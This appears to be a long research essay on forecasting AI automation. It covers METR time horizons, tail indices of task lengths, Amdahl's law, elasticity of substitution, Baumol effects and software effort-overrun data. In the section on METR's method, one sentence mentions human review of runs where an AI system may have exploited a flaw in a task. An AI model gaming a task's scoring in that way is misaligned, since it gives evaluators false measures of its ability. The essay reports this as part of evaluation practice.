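A tenfold increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may reflect how little difficulty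 increased below 30 minutes. But the leading systems had passed that range by early 2025, when Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of about 50 minutes, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

Thomas Kwa accepts that the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially, but warns against relying on any particular estimate of how much faster. In the AI Futures Project's model as of late 2025, one parameter set how much harder or easier each doubling was than the last. Changing it could move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa saw little data with which to estimate it. One of the model's developers replied that, under their own settings, constant doubling times gave a date of 2035, and that doubling times that lengthened could delay it indefinitely. The case for steady absorption is therefore stronger if it doesn't rely on faster-than-exponential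 growth. Ordinary exponential growth has a much better record and is enough to overcome most of the tails in the earlier table within a few years.

### What the evidence has to test

Tadepalli uses the formula only to calculate how fast the remaining share shrinks, but it can also be used to calculate today's share. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the time in METR's timed tasks, so a 40-hour horizon would leave 0.74 × 10^(−1.31), or 3.6%, of the hours. That would mean AI can already do about 96% of such work, which is hard to reconcile with how much of it people still do.

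Supporters of this view can answer, as Kwa did to Ho, that more realistic work is harder by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, the effective horizon is four hours, 74% of the hours remain, and AI will reach the 96% a year later. This answer holds only if the factor stays constant. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart, and that the gap is growing. If Naam is right, the horizon for real work is doubling more slowly than the one METR measures, and g_h is too high.

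The estimate of k has a similar weakness. It is based on timed tasks that took at most 18.5 hours, and the horizon is already longer than that. Any projection of further doublings therefore assumes that much longer tasks follow the same pattern, which can be checked against records of real projects.

This view also requires task length to predict where AI fails. Suppose 5% of working hours go into tasks, long or short, that require a kind of judgment AI lacks, and that longer horizons don't help with them. If people do half of all the work today, a year of 3.6-month doublings would leave them with 7.2% of the work instead of 2.4%. A second year would leave them with 5.1% instead of 0.1%, and later doublings would make almost no difference.

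The formula also holds the distribution of working hours fixed. If cheap AI labor leads people to start more projects, or larger ones, they will add new hours to the tail while AI takes over the old ones. The remaining human share would then fall more slowly than k·g_h, even if Tadepalli's figures for the tail and the horizon were right.

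## The view that the least automated tasks limit the gains

Even if AI takes over the remaining work as fast as Tadepalli's formula predicts, economists who study automation would say that how much more people can produce depends on the work AI leaves to them. If a product needs both automated and human work, making the automated part faster and cheaper eventually stops increasing output.

### Amdahl's law

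Computer engineers have a formula for this problem. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share α of the hours s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − α) + α/s).

If AI can do 90 hours of the work in a 100-hour project and is ten times as fast as people, its share takes nine hours and the people's share takes ten, so the project takes 19 hours and the speedup is 5.3. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the speedup is 9.2. Even if AI needs no time, people still need ten hours, so the speedup can't exceed ten.

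By then, making AI faster achieves little compared with widening the range of work it can do. Raising α from 90% to 95% doubles the cap to 20, and raising it to 99% lifts the cap to 100. Because α is the hours-weighted share, the cap in the engineer's lopsided week is only 1.3, despite the 90% success rate.

### How far AI can make up for human work

Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs as much human work as before. But a research team with unlimited AI programmers could run many more experiments and spend less time choosing each one. How much such trades help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If r(i) is the amount of work that goes into task i, the usual formula for total output is

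R = (∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di)^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so a task with an enormous amount of work adds almost nothing to the integral. Unlimited AI labor therefore removes the automated tasks from the calculation and leaves the human ones. If L people spread themselves evenly over the remaining share, each task gets L/(1 − α) of work. Putting this into the formula gives the ceiling that Tadepalli derives for AI research:

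L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Without AI, the same L people would produce L. The table shows how many times that amount they could produce with unlimited AI labor.

| Elasticity σ | Ceiling when AI does 50% of the work | Ceiling when AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 |

At σ = 0, the tasks must stay in fixed proportions and the ceiling equals Amdahl's cap. At σ = 1, there is no ceiling.

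The larger figures in the table would require a very large amount of AI labor. With 90% of the work automated and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's model gives 68 times the original output if AI supplies 100 times as much labor as the human researchers, and about 207 times if it supplies 1,000 times as much. At high elasticities, the supply of AI labor may therefore limit output long before the human tasks do.

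Nobody has measured σ for AI and human research labor. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, an economic model of AI automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83, which covers every row of the table. Most such models rely on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. The nearest estimates for AI research are of substitution between researchers and computing power, and they conflict on whether the two are complements. To measure σ directly, economists would have to observe how research output changes when AI labor increases on some tasks and human work on the others stays the same.

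### Baumol effects

The same reasoning applies to economic growth. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slower productivity growth expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that farming and manufacturing have shrunk in this way, while many services may have grown. They conclude that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth under AI.

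The limit comes from falling prices. If σ is 0.5 and the output of one task grows tenfold relative to total output, its price falls so far that the task's share of spending drops to a tenth of what it was. Further improvements in that task then affect a much smaller part of the economy.

Computers are the usual example of this limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who says the computer on an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

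Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power rose sharply. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1. It is weaker evidence of how far below 1 σ is, because businesses also gave computers many new tasks, which pushed the share up.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

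Jones and Tonetti used US data since 1950 to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth and what AI might add. In their model, firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper, and machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3.

No official record shows which tasks businesses automated and when. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving, the country would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital.

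The ceiling formula gives a similar result. At σ = 0.3, cutting the human share of tasks from 67% to 19% raises the ceiling about sixfold. Jones and Tonetti's measure of labor productivity rose by 2.3% a year, or about 5.4-fold, over the period, so automation could account for all of that growth.

Jones and Tonetti's result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. They calculate that machines' productivity grew 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but the gap shrinks to 0.1 points if automation proceeded at half the estimated rate. They also count every task equally, as their model requires, so the result depends on how ChatGPT divided up the work. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

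To show how much the remaining tasks matter, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much GDP would rise if the output of some tasks became free and unlimited today. Software is about 2% of GDP, and unlimited software would raise GDP by 2% if σ were 0.5 and by less if it were 0.3. Unlimited output from tasks that make up a third of GDP, an amount equal to roughly half of all workers' pay, would raise GDP by 18% at σ = 0.3. These gains are smaller than Tadepalli's ceiling because the calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so displaced workers add nothing. In an economy with only labor, moving the displaced third of workers to the remaining tasks would raise the gain to 78%.

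Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which better machines take over more tasks and the extra output funds research that improves the machines further. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the current trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite around 2060. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth in both cases eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

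*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to these bottlenecks. But the two groups also disagree about the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, private business automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry 4.2%. If longer time horizons instead cut the human share from 50% to 2.4% in a year, as in the earlier projection, the ceiling at σ = 0.3 would rise from 2.7 to about 200 times the original output.

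A low elasticity therefore produces slow growth only if automation is slow or if AI can't do a large part of the work, such as most physical work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about the speed of automation. It expects automation to happen earlier, so it predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario in the version of their paper it discusses.

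### When one poor step spoils the product

In the models so far, people can partly make up for a scarce task by doing more of the others, but sometimes this isn't possible. In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although thousands of other parts worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after the seal in 1993. In this model, a product's value depends on the quality of each step, multiplied together. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance of going right, the product is sound 90% of the time. If one step's chance falls to 50%, the product is sound only 46% of the time, and perfecting the other nine steps would raise that only to 50%.

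*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent application of this model to AI by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. In that version, firms tend to automate several tasks at once because workers can move their time and attention to the remaining tasks.

An example shows why the freed time matters. Suppose a worker divides a week equally among five tasks, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the product's value is proportional to the five qualities multiplied together. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend 25% longer on each of the other four, which multiplies the product's value by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. The machine is then worth using even if it does its task only 41% as well as the worker did. The last task is much harder to automate because the worker by then spends the whole week on it, so a machine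 would have to do it five times as well as the worker did at the start.

### Why gains may come in jumps

Under the elasticity formula, output rises smoothly as AI takes on more work. But Demirer and colleagues argue that a firm may gain little from AI for a long time and then a great deal at once, because much of the benefit comes from removing checks and handovers between steps.

Demirer and colleagues model production as steps in a fixed order. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. If AI does several neighboring steps, it can pass its work directly from one to the next, and a person checks only the final result. They call this a chain. For instance, AI might find the data, analyze them and draft a report, and a data scientist would then check only the report.

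If setting up and checking one attempt takes t hours, and AI completes the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time for the chain is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × …).

Suppose a task has three steps and AI succeeds at each one 90% of the time. Each attempt takes an hour of human time, whether it covers one step or all three. Checking every step separately takes 3.3 hours on average, while running the steps as a chain and checking only the final result takes 1.4. At a 50% success rate, separate checks take six hours and the chain takes eight, because a failure at any step ruins the whole attempt. The chain saves time only if the success rate for each step is above about 58%.

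A firm may give AI a step that a person does better, if leaving it to the person would break a chain and require another check. So the order of the steps matters, as well as AI's success rate. Demirer and colleagues consider a job in which each step takes five hours by hand or one hour per attempt with AI. AI always succeeds at half the steps but succeeds at the other half only one time in ten. With ten steps, the job takes 30 hours if easy and hard steps alternate, but 26 if the easy steps come together, because AI can then do them in one chain.

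Another of their examples shows the jump. A skilled worker does a short step that is hard for AI and hands the result to a less skilled worker, who does a longer step that is easy for AI. The costs below include wages and the handover.

| AI's success rate at the easy step | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | People do both steps | 18 |
| 50% | AI does the easy step | 14 |
| 77% | AI begins to do both steps in a chain | 12.5 |
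| 90% | AI does both steps in a chain | 4.2 |
| 100% | AI does both steps in a chain | 2 |

As the success rate rises from 25% to 77%, the cost falls by less than a third. Between 77% and 90%, it falls by two-thirds, because the firm no longer needs the skilled worker, the handover or a separate check of the hard step. Small gains from AI today are therefore weak evidence that later gains will be small.

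The size of the jump depends on how long the final check takes. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step and that the person notices every failure. If a reviewer has to trace an error in a report back through the analysis to the original data, a longer chain will save less time.

Demirer and colleagues' evidence shows that people use AI for neighboring steps, but it doesn't show that productivity jumps. They combined lists of tasks for 872 occupations with data on what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and had an OpenAI model put each occupation's tasks in order. Tasks that people did with AI were next to each other more often than in a thousand random orderings. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI use was about four or five percentage points more likely when the task immediately before or after was also done with AI. However,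 the average run of AI-assisted tasks was only 1.45 tasks long, and the comparisons don't establish cause.

Jumps within firms could also produce smooth growth across the economy. Demirer and colleagues show that if AI works better for some firms than for others, their combined output can follow an elasticity formula with σ below 1. But this result assumes that firms don't reorganize their work, so an elasticity estimated today might no longer apply if they do.

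### Redesigning work around the bottleneck

Amdahl's law and the elasticity formula treat the list of human tasks as fixed. Firms have a strong reason to change it, because the more a human task limits output, the more they gain by avoiding it. At σ = 0, a firm that has automated 90% of its work can increase its output at most tenfold. If it finds a way to do without half of the remaining work, that limit doubles to 20-fold.

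Using different workers can avoid a bottleneck. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a step takes a highly skilled worker five hours. AI succeeds only one time in eight, so managing it takes eight hours on average, but a worker who earns a fifth as much can do this. If that worker's wage is 1 per hour, the cost of the step falls from 25 to 8, even though it takes longer. A shortage of highly skilled workers then matters less.

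A firm can also change what it sells. A human tutor constantly switches between preparing material and responding to a student, so AI can take over few steps in a row. Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI may affect tutoring mainly through AI tutors that handle the whole session, once such tutors are good enough. Jones and Tonetti describe many past changes in similar terms. Farmers still till the soil, for example, but they use a tractor instead of an ox and plow.

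Redesign takes time, so AI may be able to make up for more human work over decades than in a year. Jones and Tonetti note that estimates of how easily machines replace workers already include some of this adjustment, because firms change which tasks they give to machines. They therefore treat those estimates as upper limits on σ, which measures how easily the tasks themselves substitute for one another.

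It is uncertain how much of the remaining work firms can avoid. In Demirer and colleagues' model, firms can regroup steps and change who does them, but they can't eliminate steps. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. To remove these bottlenecks, firms would need much more capable robots or customers willing to accept a different service.

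## How much work sits in long tasks: evidence from software effort records

All three views depend on how many working hours go into long tasks. Some of the best records of this come from software companies, a few of which log both the developer's time estimate for each task and the actual time it took.

The spread of task lengths in these records is easy to confuse with the spread of overrun ratios. The first determines how many hours of work are in tasks beyond an AI system's time horizon, and the second determines how well an employer can identify those tasks in advance. Because some tasks look easy and prove hard only once someone has begun them, a company can't give AI just the easy tasks and keep every hard one for people.

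Task lengths and overruns are also linked, because a task's length is its estimate multiplied by its overrun ratio. Large overruns therefore make some tasks long that nobody expected to be long.

### Overruns on single tasks

Derek Jones (not the economist Charles Jones), who collects and analyzes software engineering data, has worked on the largest public sets of task records. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines about 10,000 tasks that 22 developers estimated between 2004 and 2014 at SiP, a British company that wrote insurance software. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) examines 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, five of which were safety-critical. *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) adds 4,271 records from Kultrix, a small product studio in Ukraine.

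Derek Jones reports in *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) that, for short tasks, about 30% of estimates are accurate, about two-thirds are within a factor of two of the actual time, and 95% are within a factor of four. He adds that developers don't get better at estimating with practice.

*Over/under estimation factor for 'most estimates'* (2022) explains that the two factors come from a bell curve fitted to the logarithms of SiP's times. A bell curve puts 68% of values within one standard deviation and 95% within two, which at SiP were factors of about two and four. The CESAW estimates were less accurate, with a 95% range from 0.1 to 6.5 times the estimate. This method describes ordinary errors well, but because it assumes a bell curve, it can't show whether very large overruns are more common than the curve predicts.

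Even ordinary estimation errors make it hard to screen out long tasks in advance. Suppose a company gives an AI system only tasks that typically take an hour, and the system fails at anything over four hours. With a log-normal spread of about 0.7, which corresponds to the errors in SiP, 2% of the tasks take longer than four hours, and they account for 10% of the total time. With CESAW's spread of about 1.05, the figures are 9% and 39%.

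Bernhardsson's analysis, which also used SiP's records but left out tasks estimated at seven hours or less, suggests a much heavier tail. The median overrun ratio was exactly 1, while the mean was 1.81. Developers were right about the typical task, but the time they saved on some tasks didn't make up for large overruns on others. The 99th percentile of Bernhardsson's fitted curve is 32, so one task in a hundred takes more than 32 times its estimate. The 99th percentile would be about 5 for a log-normal with the factor-of-two rule, and about 10 for the log-normal with a spread of 1 that *Task estimation* describes for challenging software tasks.

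Bernhardsson's curve also implies that one task in 10,000 takes at least 55 million times its estimate, and that the mean ratio is infinite. The mean is infinite because Bernhardsson fitted a Student's t-distribution to the logarithms of the ratios, which gives an infinite mean whatever the data. Bernhardsson calls the model subjective and notes that it rests on one dataset.

Some of SiP's largest overruns are also bookkeeping errors. In Derek Jones's later analysis, 1,525 SiP tasks estimated at one hour took 1.6 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1 hours, so at least one must have taken more than 30 hours. But Stephen Cullum, who ran the company, found that some developers never closed certain tasks and kept recording new work under them. One task estimated at 14 hours accumulated 112.64 hours this way.

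The tail in the CESAW records seems to fall between these extremes. Jones and Nichols sorted the overrun ratios into 100 bins and found that the number of tasks per bin fell roughly as the 1.6th power of the ratio. If the bins are equally wide on a logarithmic scale, the count tail index is 1.6. Some ratios were as high as 100, and a log-normal with CESAW's spread would produce a ratio that high less than once in 61,817 tasks. So a Pareto tail seems to describe the largest overruns better, and a log-normal the rest. Nichols, who helped collect the data, guessed that some of the extreme cases were hard-to-find bugs and that others were catch-all tasks or tasks with unrealistically small estimates.

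Companies may be able to identify more of the hard tasks before starting them. Kultrix's estimates were much more accurate than SiP's. Its founder, Oleksandr Padura, attributes this to a prototype that the studio builds cheaply with a coding agent and shows to the client before anyone estimates the work. If other companies can do the same, prototypes built with AI will make it easier to decide which tasks to give to AI.

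### Overruns on whole projects

If tasks overran independently, large projects would be easy to predict, because long and short overruns would mostly cancel out. With the spread seen in SiP, the total time for a hundred equal, independent tasks would have a standard deviation of only 8% of its average, and almost no project that size would take twice as long as expected.

Real projects are much less predictable. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, and compares actual with estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean 1.8, almost the same as Bernhardsson found for tasks, but 495 projects cost more than twice their estimate. The largest ratio was 280, for a project estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

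Above a ratio of 2, the number of projects at each ratio was proportional to the ratio raised to the power −2.3. The share of projects above a given ratio falls one power more slowly, so the count tail index is 1.3. On this curve, 41% of the projects that cost more than twice their estimate would cost more than four times the estimate, and 5% would cost more than 20 times. Overruns of more than ten times were even more common than the curve predicts.

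Flyvbjerg and colleagues also tested a log-normal, but it failed both tests of fit that the power law passed, and a direct comparison favored the power law. The tail was similar for small and large projects, across types of software, and in both companies and government. The data probably understate overruns, because only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted took part and the sample excludes canceled projects.

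Cost is an imperfect measure of working time because it includes equipment and depends on wages. For the 158 projects with effort data, the count index was 1.6, the same as the CESAW tasks would have on a logarithmic scale. For the 962 projects with schedule data, it was 2.3, so calendar delays had a thinner tail. The effort figure is the most relevant, but it comes from the smallest sample.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that projects overrun so badly because their components depend on one another. They simulated a project with 300 components that each cost one unit. About half had no connections, most of the rest affected between one and five others, one affected 25, and another affected 75. In each run, one component overran by up to 280 units, and every component that depended on it, directly or indirectly, overran by the same amount. Over 5,000 runs, the overruns had a power-law tail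 similar to the one in data from real projects.

The simulation shows that dependence between components can produce a heavy tail, but not that it caused the overruns in the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the 280-unit maximum from their own records and chose the two highly connected components in advance. Clients who change their minds could also cause large overruns. Still, something must make overruns within a project occur together, or they would cancel out. If dependence between components is the cause, the projects that overrun most may also be the hardest to divide among AI agents with short time horizons.

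### How long tasks are

Tadepalli compares task lengths from METR's timed tasks, a METR study of experienced open-source developers, and GDPval. The 246 issues from the developer study involved fixing bugs and adding features in the developers' own projects. For GDPval, professionals reported how long each task takes them.

| Task lengths in hours | METR's timed tasks | Open-source issues, forecast | Open-source issues, actual | GDPval |
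|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 96 | 246 | 246 | 1,320 |
| A quarter are shorter than | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Median | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 |
| A quarter are longer than | 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8 |
| Longest | 18.5 | 6 | 10 | 605 |
| Share of hours in tasks over 4 hours | 74% | 9% | 32% | Not published |
| Share of hours in tasks over 8 hours | 37% | 0% | 10% | Not published |

Among the open-source issues, overruns created long tasks. Before starting, the developers expected issues longer than four hours to take 9% of their time, but the 21 issues that ran that long took 32%, even though the median issue was shorter than forecast. Someone who used the forecasts to decide which issues were too long for AI would have missed most of the hours spent on these long issues.

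The 74% for METR's tasks is more than twice the 32% for the open-source issues, but neither set of tasks represents an ordinary year of work. METR built its suite to test AI, and for the open-source study it asked developers for issues that would take no more than two hours and told them to split longer ones.

SiP and CESAW recorded ordinary work, and their published results give a rough value for σ_T, the log-normal spread of task lengths. At SiP, time estimates explained about 70% of the variation in the logarithm of actual time, and estimation errors accounted for the other 30%. The errors had a spread of 0.7 and therefore a variance of 0.49, so the total variance is 0.49/0.3, or about 1.6, and σ_T is about 1.3. In CESAW, time estimates explained 52% of the variation, which gives a σ_T of about 1.5.

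The log-normal formula given earlier implies that the longest 10% of tasks took up half of the total time at SiP, and the longest 7% took up half in CESAW. The spread of 1.5 used in earlier examples is therefore realistic for recorded software tasks, while a spread of 2 would be unusually wide.

Whole projects vary much more. Among the projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, the median cost was $0.9 million and the mean was $14.7 million, which implies a spread of about 2.4 if costs are log-normal. The most expensive project cost $8.7 billion, or 15% of the sample's total cost. Long tasks may therefore hold a modest share of the work or most of it, depending largely on whether a forecaster counts tasks or projects.

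It is less clear whether task lengths follow a log-normal or a Pareto distribution. Nichols found that software component sizes were roughly log-normal. Jones and Nichols fitted task times in the largest CESAW project with the sum of two exponential curves, which has a thinner tail than a log-normal or Pareto distribution.

GDPval's tail, by contrast, appears heavier than a log-normal's. A log-normal that matches GDPval's quartiles of two, four and eight hours has a spread of about 1. Under that distribution, the chance that even one of 1,320 tasks would last 605 hours or more is less than one in a thousand. One professional did report 605 hours, but may have been mistaken or have combined several pieces of work.

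### How reliable the tail index is

The table shows the estimates behind Tadepalli's hours tail index, k, with its central value of 1.31 and range of 0.52 to 1.87.

| Data | Tail begins at | Tasks in the tail | Count index a | Hours index k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 1 hour | 27 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| | 2 hours | 19 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| | 4 hours | 15 | 1.74 | 1.31 |
| Open-source issues | 1 hour | 148 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
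| | 2 hours | 68 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| | 4 hours | 21 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| GDPval | 8 hours | 330 | 1.34 | Not available |

An exact Pareto tail would have the same index wherever the fit began, but in each of the first two datasets k more than doubles as the starting point rises from one hour to four. The index k would also equal a − 1, but the gap between a and k is never more than 0.47.

Missing long tasks would explain both problems. In a Pareto tail with a = 1.74, about one in 14 tasks longer than four hours would exceed 18.5 hours, the length of the longest task in METR's sample. Those tasks would hold about a third of the hours in the tail. A sample with 15 tasks in the tail should contain about one of them. Without it, hours appear to fall off too quickly as tasks get longer, which makes k too high. The count index is probably too high as well, but by less, because one missing task is a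 small part of the count.

The long tasks are missing partly because of how Tadepalli chose the sample. METR's suite contains 31 tasks that METR estimates would take a person at least eight hours, but people have completed only five of them while being timed. Tadepalli reasonably left out the other 26 because their lengths are guesses, but this removed most of the tasks that matter for the tail.

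The tail might also in fact thin out, as a log-normal does. The index of a log-normal rises with task length, so a fit that starts at four hours gives a higher k than one that starts at one hour. We can't tell from the table whether the tail thins out in this way or is a Pareto tail whose longest tasks are missing. If it does thin out, k will keep rising for longer tasks, as in the earlier log-normal examples.

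These samples are too small to settle the matter. With 15 tasks, the standard error of the count index is about 0.45, so its 95% range is about 0.9 to 2.6. GDPval has 330 tasks of more than eight hours, but only its quartiles and maximum are public, so the estimate of 1.34 depends on the longest task. If that task had taken 300 hours instead of 605, the estimate would be 1.6.

The next table shows how much difference this makes. It uses the Pareto formula and a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months. The first row uses Tadepalli's k, and the other two use a − 1. None of these figures is an observed rate of automation.

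| Hours index k | Based on | Remaining work automated by one doubling | Time to automate 90% of the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | METR's timed tasks, weighted by hours | 60% | 9 months |
| 0.74 | METR's timed tasks, a − 1 | 40% | 16 months |
| 0.34 | GDPval, a − 1 | 21% | 35 months |

The project overruns suggest values of k near the bottom of the table. If overruns are as common on large projects as on small ones, which is roughly what Flyvbjerg and colleagues found, then total cost and effort have tails at least as heavy as those of the overruns. The count indices of 1.3 for cost and 1.6 for effort would then give a k of no more than 0.3 and 0.6, respectively. These limits apply only if an AI system has to take on a whole project at once.

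So Tadepalli's central estimate probably overstates how much work each doubling automates, perhaps by a factor of two or three. But even with the heaviest tail in the table, the delay is a couple of years if horizons keep growing at the same pace and task length is what limits AI.

### Who decides how long a task is

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to decide where each task begins and ends. METR's research-engineering tasks, for example, have an eight-hour limit chosen by their designers. METR also pays its human testers a bonus for speed and measures length only from successful attempts, which probably makes the recorded times too short.

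Companies make similar choices for their own reasons. When a client asked SiP for a large piece of work, SiP recorded a single placeholder task with a rough estimate. If the client wanted to go ahead, SiP usually canceled the placeholder and replaced it with several smaller tasks. On the CESAW projects, coaches told developers to finish two to four tasks a week and treated any task lasting more than a couple of weeks as a sign of trouble. The thin tail in the largest project may exist only because its managers followed this advice.

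The way developers log their time can change quickly, as it did at Kultrix. Until mid-June 2025, many of its tasks had logged times above 15 hours. After that, the average was 5.6 hours, with a standard deviation of 2.7 hours. *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* attributes the earlier figures to developers who were still learning to log their time by task, and excludes those figures. Long tasks largely disappeared from the records, though the work itself may have changed little.

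The CESAW teams also split a typical feature into design, coding, reviews and testing, with a separate record for each. If AI can't do those parts separately, the records make the tail look too thin. Catch-all tasks make the tail look too heavy, because they combine many short, unrelated jobs into what looks like one long task.

Task records also leave out much of the working week. Developers on the CESAW projects normally spent only 10 to 20 hours a week on tracked tasks. They spent the rest on meetings, support and other work, and nobody knows how the lengths of those activities are distributed.

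Existing data could resolve some of the uncertainty. Estimating a count index of 1.74 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 300 tasks in the tail. The SiP and CESAW records are public and probably contain that many tasks of more than four hours, but Tadepalli did not use them. Researchers could remove the catch-all tasks and duplicate entries, then calculate the share of hours in long tasks directly.

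To learn how much work is in long tasks, researchers would need to follow a representative group of workers for a year or more and account for all their hours, including those spent on projects their employers later cancel. The records would have to show what each person expected at the start and which tasks depended on one another. To test whether a long task can be divided, researchers could then give parts of it to people who have only written instructions and measure how much extra time they need. If they need little, AI systems with short horizons could do much of the work that companies now record as long projects.

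## Whether the time a task takes people predicts where AI fails

Long tasks take up much of the working time in software, but this matters for a forecast only if AI fails at those tasks. Tadepalli's formula assumes that an AI system completes every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. In METR's results on software tasks, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, but without a sharp cutoff. In 2026, MIT researchers published a much larger study of ordinary text-based work and found that success hardly fell as tasks got longer.

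### How METR fits the success curve

METR first times professionals, who get the same instructions as the AI systems and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For 21 tasks, they had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

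Each AI system then attempts every task several times. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and METR has people review any run in which the system may have exploited a flaw in the task.

METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is

1 / (1 + (T/h)^β),

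where β sets how steeply success falls. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/T)^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons gives β. The measured ratios of four to six put β between about 0.8 and 1. At a ratio of five, β is 0.86, and making a task ten times longer divides the odds of success by about seven.

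Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025. In the revised version, horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The 207-day doubling time has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind these figures took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer tasks as AI improved. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228.

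The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, the source of the 3.6-month doubling time, also tested work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these tasks take people less time than the software projects that the same models complete, something other than length makes them hard.

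### How well length predicts failure on METR's tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes people was "strongly predictive" of AI success, accounting for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. A possible reason, the paper suggested, is that AI agents seemed to have the skills for single steps but struggled to string many together.

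Some of this correlation may come from combining different kinds of tasks. The original suite contained 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks ranging from one minute to 30 hours, and seven research-engineering tasks of eight hours each. Success rates dropped abruptly between the single-step tasks and the software tasks, which suggests the two sets differed in more than length.

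Fithian and Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, tested the relationship using item-response theory, a method developed for scoring exams. Their model estimates each task's difficulty from which AI systems fail at it, much as an exam question is judged hard if even good students get it wrong. At the same time, it estimates how difficulty rises with the time a task takes people. They consider human time a good predictor if it accounts for at least about half of the variation in difficulty. METR's tasks meet that standard overall, but not in the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes.

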